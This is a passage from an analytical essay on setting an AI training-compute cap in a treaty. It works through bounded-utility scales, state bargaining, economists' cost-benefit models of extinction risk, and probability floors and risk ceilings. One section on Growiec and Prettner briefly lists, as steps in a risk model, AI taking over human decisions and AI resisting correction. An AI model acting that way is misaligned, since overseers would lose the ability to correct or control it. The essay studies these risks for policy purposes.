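where B is the bound. The first million deaths use up 0.1% of the scale. Once 8 billion people have died, another million deaths count about 3,000 times less. Killing everyone alive is only 1.8% worse than killing half of them, so someone who followed this scale would choose a 98% chance that everyone dies, with a 2% chance that nobody does, over the certain deaths of 4 billion people. Beckstead and Thomas's "timidity" leads to choices of this kind.

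Replacing the billion in the formula with a trillion fixes this example, because the scale is then almost linear up to 8 billion deaths. But if people who would otherwise have lived in the future also count, there could be many trillions of victims. The scale flattens out again at those numbers, so even huge differences in the number of victims barely matter. For the first million deaths to count as much as before, the bound must also be a thousand times higher, which allows a much larger H and therefore a cap much closer to zero.

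A bound on total loss also lets distant events influence a choice, as Beckstead and Thomas warned. Suppose a disaster on a distant planet has already killed 8 billion people. On the original scale, a cap that saved a million lives here would then be worth about 3,000 times less, although it would cost just as much. This violates a form of separability that Millner calls existence independence, which says that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether there are other people who would be equally well off under both. He uses it to criticise average utilitarianism, but it counts equally against a scale that flattens out as losses accumulate across the universe.

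If an analyst applied the bound to each catastrophe separately and left distant planets out, many catastrophes together could produce an unlimited loss. The total would also depend on whether the analyst counted a war and the famine after it as one catastrophe or two.

### Adding up different people's utilities

Even if every person's utility is bounded, society's may not be. Millner gives an example in which everyone has the same consumption, C, but people differ in how much they fear poverty:

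U(C) = −(v + C)^(−φ)

The number v is positive and the same for everyone, and φ (phi) is higher for people who are more averse to risk. Each person's utility at zero consumption is finite. If v is 0.1, that utility is −10 for someone with a φ of 1 and −10 billion for someone with a φ of 10.

Suppose that people with a high φ are exponentially rare, so that only 1 person in e^φ has a φ at least that high. About 1 person in 22,000 then has a φ above 10. At zero consumption, each one-unit increase in φ makes people 2.7 times rarer but makes the loss ten times worse, so the most fearful people dominate the total, which is infinite. With these numbers, the total is infinite once consumption falls to about 27% of today's level, even though the example doesn't involve a fat tail.

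The sum is infinite only if φ has no upper limit in the population. Among 8 billion people, someone has the highest φ, so the sum is finite, though a handful of people might account for nearly all of it. Millner accepts that one could also reject his assumptions about v or about how φ varies. A more direct solution is to give everyone the same bound, for instance by measuring each person's utility from 0 to 1, so that the total can never exceed the number of people. But this means deciding that the worst outcome is equally bad for everybody, an ethical judgement that cannot be inferred from people's choices.

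The example also casts doubt on a common way of estimating how much society fears catastrophe. Nordhaus argued that people don't seem willing to pay much to avoid disasters, since they spend very little on defence against asteroids. Millner replies that small groups make those spending decisions and are unlikely to include the most risk-averse people. Governments can often ignore individual risk aversion when people's risks are unrelated, because good and bad luck average out across a large population, but they can't ignore it when a catastrophe would hit everyone at once.

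### Choosing a bound in a treaty

States negotiating a cap would face the same problem of aggregation. Suppose one state thinks a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and another thinks 100,000, and they agree on everything else in the illustrative model. The best cap is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the less worried state and 4.3 × 10^22 for the more worried one. They might try to split the difference in several ways:

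| What they average | Resulting cap, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| The two losses | 8.6 × 10^22 |
| The orders of magnitude | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| The two caps | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The loosest of these results is about 25 times the strictest, though each looks like a fair compromise. Averaging the losses also rewards exaggeration, because a state that claimed a loss of 100 million units could lower the cap almost on its own, much like the most fearful people in Millner's example. A median would be harder to manipulate, but it needs at least three parties, and the executive council in MIRI's draft initially has two.

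Bargaining would probably favour the less worried state. If having no treaty is equivalent to a cap of 10^27, that state expects to lose 100 units without a treaty, while the other expects to lose 10,000. The less worried state can therefore more credibly threaten to walk away. But its leverage is limited, because it would lose only ten units even under a near-zero cap of 10^17, so by its own figures it should accept almost any cap rather than none.

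Negotiators could avoid discussing how bad a catastrophe would be by arguing directly about FLOP, the unit both draft treaties use, but a cap still implies a view about the loss. In the illustrative model, 10^24 FLOP is the best cap if a catastrophe causes a loss of about 4,300 units. The best cap depends on the loss relative to what a state gives up with each cut, so a state's preferred cap alone doesn't reveal how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If a country with leading AI companies would give up ten times as much as another country, but also thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, both would want the same cap.

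Agreeing on how to value lives wouldn't be easy either. The estimate of 80,000 units values every life at the American figure. If each country used its own figure, deaths in poor countries would count for less. A government might also count only its own citizens. At $10 million each, the deaths of about 340 million Americans come to 3,400 units, and if the United States also bore the whole cost of the cap, its best cap would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting everyone in the world at the same figure gives 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

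## What cost-benefit models with finite losses recommend

Cost-benefit models that treat extinction as a finite loss compare it with what people would gain from AI. Several economists and philosophers have estimated how much extinction risk those gains would justify, and their answers range from about 0.3% to 97%. They disagree mostly about how much to value longer lives and extra wealth, not about how dangerous AI is.

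### Faster growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year but might also kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, and society chooses how many years to continue. It should go on as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

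Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. In his model, society should use AI while this ratio is below 10, so it should start using AI now. The ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion. If it is 1 (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If it is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. But if the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society shouldn't start at all at either level of risk aversion. Jones says both yearly risks are "completely made up".

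His second model is closer to a single decision about whether to build advanced AI. Humanity either dies out at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting, compared with ordinary growth of 2% a year:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
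| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk because utility has an upper limit. With a relative risk aversion of 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth would bring the discounted average to 6.5. Infinite consumption would add only 0.5, so it is worth at most a 0.5/7, or 7.1%, chance of losing everything.

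If relative risk aversion is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a value above 1.

The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because an extra year of life is worth about as much as the years before it. In the last column, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk at a relative risk aversion of 2 then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

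In Jones's model, concern for future generations makes society more cautious if AI only makes people richer, but less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. When he discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, while the acceptable risk for infinite consumption and halved mortality rises from 30% to 91%. The rise is partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Someone who cares only about the average welfare of the people alive each year wouldn't count the larger population as a gain.

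Jones says his models omit two important considerations. The first is that society might be able to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. The second is that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. His models treat it as no worse, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but he accepts that the other view could justify more caution.

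The choice of risk aversion is also a problem. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cites studies suggesting that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5 to 1%, which in Jones's framework implies a relative risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8. In that range, the value of a year of life never rises enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the optimal policy in Jones's first model is then to keep using AI indefinitely, which makes extinction almost certain. Few people would accept that, so it is probably a better reason to distrust the model than to take the gamble.

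### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the danger as given and considers how much to spend to reduce it. As Lashkari restates the condition, people should spend until one more dollar each reduces everyone's risk of death by 1 divided by the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, they should stop when another dollar each would reduce the risk by less than one in 10 million.

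Rearranging this gives

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × (value of a life ÷ consumption)

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A low-end example sets it at 0.01, so that doubling the budget would reduce the risk by less than 1% of its original level. The extinction risk is 1%. A life is worth 180 times yearly consumption, which is $10 million divided by about $55,000. Then

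0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So even if the money does very little good, people should spend about 1.8% of consumption, or $1,000 each. For comparison, Lashkari puts all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP.

The main estimate is much higher, at about 16% of an income of $86,000 per person, or nearly $14,000. With a 1% risk and a $10 million life, the condition gives this figure if effectiveness is about 0.14. In the full model, the risk that remains after spending x is

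δ(x) = δ₀ (1 − φ + φ e^(−ξTx))

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, ξ is how well the money works and T is how long the spending lasts. If φ is 0.5, no budget can do better than halve the risk. Nobody has measured φ or ξ.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admires Jones's paper but has several doubts about it. Jones compares AI with COVID-19. The deaths from COVID-19 and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear, but it's less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve. Lashkari is also wary of surveys of AI experts. Finally, he argues that people will learn more about the danger as they adopt AI, so calculating a single decision in advance may be the wrong approach.

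His most relevant doubt is whether safety spending and AI development are separate choices. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A compute cap certainly would, since its main downside is the AI that people would go without. The 16% figure is therefore not a budget for enforcing a cap.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can outperform people at every economically valuable task. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability:

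- p₁: such AI arrives.
- p₂: it takes over the main decisions from people.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first but later go wrong, and it resists correction.

The probability of catastrophe is p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]. If every step has a 50% chance, this comes to 19%. The two economists work out how much risk a planner who wanted the best for humanity would tolerate, without claiming to know the true values.

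They assume that growth would jump from 1.75% to 30% a year after a takeover. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should build the AI only in these cases:

- If extinction is certain to follow, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If the only danger is immediate extinction, its probability must be below 0.28%.
- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction and a further chance of extinction after 50 years, the second chance must be below 1.2%.

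If the danger keeps growing with consumption, the planner should never build it.

A tolerance of 0.28% is far stricter than anything in Jones's table, even though the assumed growth is three times as fast. The reason seems to be how the model values life. It sets utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If an American consumes $40,000 a year, as Jones assumes, the minimum is less than a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 times yearly consumption, compared with six times in Jones's models. Using Jones's value of life and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

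Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to make such AI completely safe. They use logarithmic utility, which they regard as conservative. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Because consumption is growing by 30% a year, this would put them only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The calculation assumes that the money removes the risk entirely, which Jones's spending model does not.

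They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that people should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption even if the risk is below 0.01%, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. The 10% figure seems to be a mistake. They match LeCun's estimate by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely, but 10% is what people would pay if a takeover had already happened, when the same assumptions give a risk of about 2%. For a risk of 0.01%, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their formula gives about 0.2% of consumption.

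They answer the objection that advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers by arguing that the risk from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the extinction risks it might remove. This is a reasonable answer for asteroids and pandemics, but it doesn't address ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which made a big difference to Jones's results.

### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

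Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should be a priority, often because so many people could live then. Shulman and Thornley think governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, not longtermism, to set policy on catastrophes, because citizens of a democracy wouldn't accept the extreme sacrifices that longtermism could require for tiny reductions in risk.

Shulman and Thornley argue that such sacrifices aren't needed. Valuing only the lives of present citizens, as governments already do for road safety, is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. If the deaths of all Americans are valued at the earlier figure of 3,400 units, or $3,400 trillion, reducing the risk of those deaths by 1 in 1,000 is worth $3.4 trillion. They believe that a policy based on such calculations would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist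 one. Citizens could also choose to pay somewhat more out of concern for future generations.

This gives governments a reason to stop lowering a cap once a further cut would save too few present lives to justify its cost. The last few cuts in the illustrative model would fail that test. Shulman and Thornley can accept the longtermist objection that future people count whether or not voters care about them, because their argument is about what a democratic government can justify to its citizens.

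### The people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also leaves out future generations but reaches a much less cautious conclusion. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately therefore increases life expectancy as long as

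(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. Even with 1,400 years, discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit to about 44%, because most of the extra years are so far away.

In practice, people could also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die each year, so it's worth waiting only while each year of safety research reduces the risk by roughly that much or more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many cases. These are for safety research that cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year:

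| Risk if launched now | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A near-zero compute cap would stop development before such a system existed. MIRI would reply that a finished system may be impossible to contain.

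He also warns that a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterward. The restrictions on research and hardware in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent some of this, but they would make the agreement harder to enforce.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expects people to quote it in support of acceleration, although its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible moral view, but its implications are still worth working out.

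That reply is fair, but it means the 97% figure isn't enough to decide what governments should do. Bostrom himself says other important factors would have to be considered. His older calculation about a delay of 10 million years shows that counting future generations could justify a far longer wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

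The elderly and the seriously ill would gain most from an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would therefore make the best launch date earlier. But young, healthy people have more to lose, and everyone would have to take the same gamble.

### How the models compare

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Form of utility | Risk assumed | Recommendation |
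|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on growth | everyone, with the future discounted | no ceiling at a risk aversion of 1; a ceiling at 2 or 3 | one-time extinction | at a risk aversion of 2, accept up to 4.9%, or 29% with longer lives |
| Jones, on spending, as restated by Lashkari | people alive today | value of a statistical life | about 1% in the simple example | spend 1.8% of consumption in the low-end example, 16% of income in the main estimate |
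| Growiec and Prettner | the average person in each year, with the future discounted | a ceiling at a risk aversion of 1.5 | immediate, delayed or growing | accept up to 0.28% if the risk is immediate |
| Shulman and Thornley | a country's present citizens | value of a statistical life | published estimates, mostly 5 to 10% | spend more, as long as the benefits exceed the costs |
| Bostrom | people alive today | years of life, with discounting and diminishing returns in some versions | 1 to 99% at first, falling with research | launch fairly soon, often after a short pause |

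Two of these models concern spending, which isn't directly comparable with an acceptable risk. A 0.28% standard also isn't necessarily stricter in practice than a 4.9% one, because the promised benefits differ.

### From an acceptable risk to a cap

None of these models produces a figure in FLOP. Jones's planner chooses how long to use AI or whether to adopt it, and Bostrom's chooses a launch date. To get a compute cap from them, an analyst would need two functions:

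- **Catastrophe probability by cap:** how likely a catastrophe is if nobody may train a model above a given number of FLOP.
- **Benefit forgone by cap:** how much of what AI could offer people would lose under that limit.

The illustrative model uses an invented catastrophe probability and an invented cost for the cap. Suppose we keep its probability, C/10^28 for a cap of C FLOP, but change the cost so that each of the ten tenfold cuts from 10^27 to 10^17 FLOP gives up a tenth of the benefits of advanced AI. The highest acceptable extinction risk in each cost-benefit model measures how much those benefits are worth. If they are worth a 4.9% risk of extinction, for instance, each cut has to remove about half a percentage point of risk to be worthwhile.

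| Source of the acceptable risk | Acceptable risk | Best cap, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, main case | 0.28% | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Jones, the same with longer lives | 29% | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Bostrom, without discounting | 97% | 4.2 × 10^26 |

These caps illustrate the method and aren't recommendations. They differ by a factor of about 350, even though all four rows use the same probability of catastrophe.

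Changing how the benefits depend on compute can matter just as much, and the same change can make the best cap stricter in one case and looser in another. Suppose that nine-tenths of the benefits disappear with the first cut, from 10^27 to 10^26, because only the largest models can transform medicine and the economy. In Jones's case without longer lives, the first cut is still worth making because it removes nine percentage points of risk and gives up benefits worth 4.4. Few benefits are left to lose after that, so the best cap falls to 2.4 × 10^24. With longer lives, the first cut gives up benefits worth 26 points, so the best cap stays at 10^27.

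The two functions are probably related. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity. If so, a cap low enough to prevent superintelligence would also rule out most of its benefits. People would still have smaller, specialised models and, if the treaty allowed it, existing ones.

The benefit forgone also depends on how long the cap lasts. Bostrom estimates that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. If superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would lose as many lives as a 0.8% chance of killing everyone alive would on average. It couldn't save them all immediately, because new treatments take time to test and distribute, so the loss in the first year would be lower. A ten-year cap might therefore lose far more than ten times as much as a one-year cap, and modeling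 the benefit as a function of FLOP alone would leave that out.

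## Probability floors and risk ceilings

Negotiators who distrust estimates of AI's benefits, or who think the loss from a catastrophe is infinite, could choose a probability and base the treaty on it. They could use it as a probability floor, leaving less likely catastrophes out of the calculation, or as a risk ceiling, forbidding any compute cap that leaves a higher chance of catastrophe, whatever its benefits.

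### How the two rules choose a cap

A probability floor, which lets people ignore small risks, and a risk ceiling, which bans large ones, lead to the same cap if the loss from catastrophe is infinite. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, a cap of C FLOP leaves a C/10^28 chance of catastrophe, and each tenfold cut below 10^27 costs one unit. Suppose the floor or ceiling is set at one in 10,000. With a floor, every cap above 10^24 FLOP has an infinite expected loss. At 10^24 and below, the catastrophe is ignored and only the cost of the cap counts, so the best choice is the highest of these caps, 10^24. A ceiling forbids every cap above 10^24, and negotiators who are content with any permitted risk will also choose 10^24 because it is the least costly cap left.

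Both rules therefore select the highest cap whose risk doesn't exceed the number. In this model that is the number multiplied by 10^28:

| Floor or ceiling | Cap, in FLOP | Cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^24 | 3 units |
| 1 in a million | 10^22 | 5 units |
| 1 in 100 million | 10^20 | 7 units |

The rules can lead to different caps if the loss from a catastrophe is finite. Suppose that loss is 100 units and the number is still one in 10,000. A cap of 10^24 means a loss of three units, while a cap of 4.3 × 10^25 has an expected loss of 1.8 units even with the catastrophe included. Someone using a floor would therefore choose the looser cap, but someone using a ceiling would still have to choose 10^24. In this model, the two rules lead to different caps whenever the loss from a catastrophe is below about 1,600 units.

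Some people might treat a risk ceiling only as a maximum and still count the risk that remains below it. For a loss of a million units, they would set the cap at 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the same as with no ceiling. If the loss is infinite, the remaining risk still pushes the cap towards zero.

Both the probability floor and the risk ceiling have to apply to the risk that the cap controls, rather than to total risk. If the background risk is 1%, no cap can bring the total below one in 10,000. Risks that the cap itself creates cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, each tenfold cut added one percentage point of other risk, and the lowest possible total was 1.8%. A ceiling of 1% on total risk would therefore have ruled out every option, including having no treaty.

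### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, proposed in 1714 that people should ignore very improbable cases, however much those cases add to the expectation. Bradley Monton defends this idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will with high probability end up needlessly "poor and on death's door".

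*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports that Monton thinks rationality requires people to ignore tiny probabilities, while Nicholas Smith thinks it only permits them to. Smith wanted a way to value the Pasadena game, whose total depends on the order in which the results are added. With a floor of one in 10,000, everything after the 13th coin toss drops out, and the rest add up to about $0.73 in any order. With a floor of one in a million, the total is $0.72, so the exact floor hardly matters in this game.

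It matters much more for a compute cap. Kosonen lists three thresholds that people have proposed:

| Proposed by | Threshold | Where it comes from | Cap in the illustrative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | 10^24 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | how much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | the chance of 50 tails in a row | 5 × 10^12 |

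In the 18th century, Buffon and Condorcet set their thresholds at risks that wouldn't worry a reasonable person. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. That seems fine for someone deciding whether to play a game of chance, but it gives the parties to a treaty no way to settle a disagreement. Monton's own floor would also be little help to opponents of a near-zero cap, since a phone could perform 5 × 10^12 operations in about five seconds.

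Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for a floor. Evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, and in some of those cases there are good reasons to round the probability down to zero. This fits the last few cuts in the illustrative model, where nobody could tell a probability of 9 in 100 million from zero. But evidence that coarse may not distinguish 9 in 100 million from 9 in 100,000 either, in which case rounding down needs further justification.

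### One catastrophe, many scenarios

Anyone who uses a probability floor has to decide what counts as one catastrophe. Kosonen points out that an analyst could split the risk of extinction by asteroid into one-hour scenarios, such as an impact on 4 January 2055 between 13:00 and 14:00. Each scenario would have a probability below any ordinary floor.

AI risk could also be split into pieces small enough to fall below a probability floor. Toby Ord's 10% risk over a century is about one in 9 million per hour, so a floor of one in a million would exclude all of it. In the illustrative model, the 10% risk under a cap of 10^27 FLOP could consist of 2,000 equally likely scenarios, such as different pathogens or different ways of losing control, each with a probability of one in 20,000. A floor of one in 10,000 would then exclude the whole risk, and the best cap would be 10^27, which costs nothing,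 even if the loss is infinite. Someone who applied the same floor to the combined risk would choose 10^24.

A natural solution is to treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. But extinction on 15 February is very slightly different in value from extinction on 16 February, so this still allows an analyst to split the risk. Grouping outcomes by value can also produce absurd rankings. Kosonen describes two space programmes that might extend humanity's lifespan, at the same small cost. The table gives the result in billions of years:

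| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| D | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2, and it is better if event B happens. A floor of just over 2% (unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple) excludes both programmes' chances of five billion years, which are 2% for Programme 1 and 1% for Programme 2. That leaves Programme 1 with a 3% chance of two billion years and Programme 2 with a 4% chance, so the worse programme ranks higher.

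Kosonen considers a more plausible version, called tail discounting, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and trims a total probability equal to the floor from each end. Splitting a catastrophe into scenarios doesn't change the ranking, so it no longer makes the risk disappear. In the illustrative model, trimming a probability of one in 10,000 from the bad end has almost the same effect as assuming that runs up to 10^24 FLOP are safe, except that the negotiators have chosen that threshold without evidence for it.

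However, extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. If the chance of a future worse than extinction, perhaps one full of suffering, exceeds the floor, tail discounting removes only part of that chance and leaves the whole risk of extinction in the calculation. Kosonen thinks this is probably the case. If so, this kind of floor doesn't help someone who considers extinction an unbounded loss.

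A treaty avoids the splitting problem if it sets a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe. If regulators instead set a separate limit for each type of disaster, a developer could still meet the limits by dividing disasters into more types.

### A thousand small risks

Buffon's threshold was a daily risk, and over a year it adds up to about 3.6%.

Training runs can add up in the same way. Suppose a treaty permits any run with at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers carry out 1,000 such runs. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

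1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.0009995

or about one in 1,000. Every run complies, but the total is a thousand times the limit. To keep the total at one in a million, each run could have a risk of only one in a billion.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the runs' risks are independent. If all 1,000 runs are the same size and use the same methods, and the only uncertainty is whether that size exceeds the danger threshold, the runs are probably either all safe or all dangerous, and the total risk could stay close to one in a million. The total is more likely to grow if each run has its own chance of going wrong, for example because developers use different data or because each new model gives criminals another chance to steal one.

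Defenders of probability floors usually answer that people should judge similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends ignoring tiny probabilities, treats wearing a seat belt on every journey as a single policy, whose total benefit is large enough to matter. Smith and Monton make a similar reply to a related objection. Applying this to AI means deciding which training runs to group together. A company might count only its own runs this year, while a treaty body would want to count everyone's for as long as the treaty lasted. Grouping more runs together makes the limit on each run stricter.

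The same problem arises for people trying to reduce the risk. In one of Kosonen's examples, a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. A donor whose probability floor is higher than that would ignore the reduction and give to a malaria charity, although a million such donors together might reduce the risk by an amount that none of them would ignore. A small country could use the same reasoning to stay out of a treaty.

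### Paying to change one's mind

Judging choices together doesn't solve every problem. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who ignore small probabilities violate independence, the principle that if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, all else being equal. Violating it exposes them to a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves them certain to lose.

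Suppose a state uses a probability floor of one in 10,000 and ignores any risk below it. It has promised to adopt a costly precaution if a new training method works, which has a 10% chance. Without the precaution, a working method would carry a one-in-5,000 risk of catastrophe. Before the state knows whether the method works, the risk is only one in 50,000, so it ignores the risk and pays a small fee to get out of its promise. The fee is wasted either way. If the method fails, the promise would not have required anything. If it works, the risk rises to one in 5,000, which is above the floor, so the state takes the precaution after all.

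Kosonen concludes that this problem makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* adds that the view needs a way to tell which improbable outcomes to ignore, because in a big enough lottery every outcome is improbable. It argues that any way of doing this leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those the floor was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

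These objections are serious if a floor is meant as a theory of rational choice, but they matter less if it is just a way to save time. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes such cut-offs as widespread in American risk regulation. For instance, agencies use a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and building codes use the earthquake expected once in 475 years. According to the paper, fully rational policymakers would have no reason to use cut-offs. Real policymakers have limited time and attention, which probably justifies some cut-offs, but it isn't clear which.

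Negotiators will have to study the main danger that a treaty is supposed to prevent, so limited attention is a poor reason to exclude it, though it is a good reason not to investigate every far-fetched story about how an AI system might end the world. The cancer cut-off is also a bad model for extinction, because it depends only on the risk to each person. If 8 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 will die. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together gives each person the same risk, so it would pass the same test.

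Weitzman's complaint about cut-offs was more practical: the answer depends on where the analyst puts them. Whether this is a problem for a compute cap depends on how the danger is distributed. The next table applies the same numbers to the original model and to two earlier variants, one in which runs up to 10^25 FLOP are safe and one in which the 10% risk is spread evenly over the ten tenfold steps from 10^17 to 10^27:

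| Floor or ceiling | Original model | Runs up to 10^25 are safe | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 10^17 |
| 1 in a million | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^17 |

Weitzman's complaint applies to the original model, where making the acceptable risk 100 times smaller makes the cap 100 times stricter. In the other two columns, the acceptable risk hardly affects the cap, but the caps differ between columns by a factor of about 100 million. Agreeing on an acceptable risk therefore wouldn't settle the cap, because the parties would also have to agree on how risk varies with compute, which nobody knows.

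### The atomic bomb and particle colliders

The best-known risk ceiling comes from the atomic bomb project. In 1942 some physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

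It is doubtful that anyone ever calculated such a probability. Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, describes a demand for a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea, and gives no figure. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later insisted that ignition had been impossible, not merely unlikely. In a 1946 report, Edward Teller and two colleagues also concluded that it wouldn't happen, but they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Buck's figure, if genuine, would give a cap of 3 × 10^22 FLOP in the illustrative model.

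Physicists have published probabilities of catastrophe for particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. One fear was that the RHIC, a collider in New York State, could create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the planet into more of the same. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) report in *Probing the Improbable* that one influential analysis used this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

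The physicist Adrian Kent found mistakes in how different versions of the first analysis stated its probabilities. In a 2004 paper he also objected that physicists had called such bounds reassuring without considering how many people would die. With 6.5 billion people alive, an annual risk of two in a billion allows an expected 13 deaths a year. Kent argued that to be as strict as existing policy on radiation, a collider's risk of catastrophe would have to be below about one in 10^15 a year, even without counting future generations. He wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in it.

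People worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole. Physicists published no probability for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below one in 10^40 at a conference. The paper objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater than that.

### Mistakes in safety arguments

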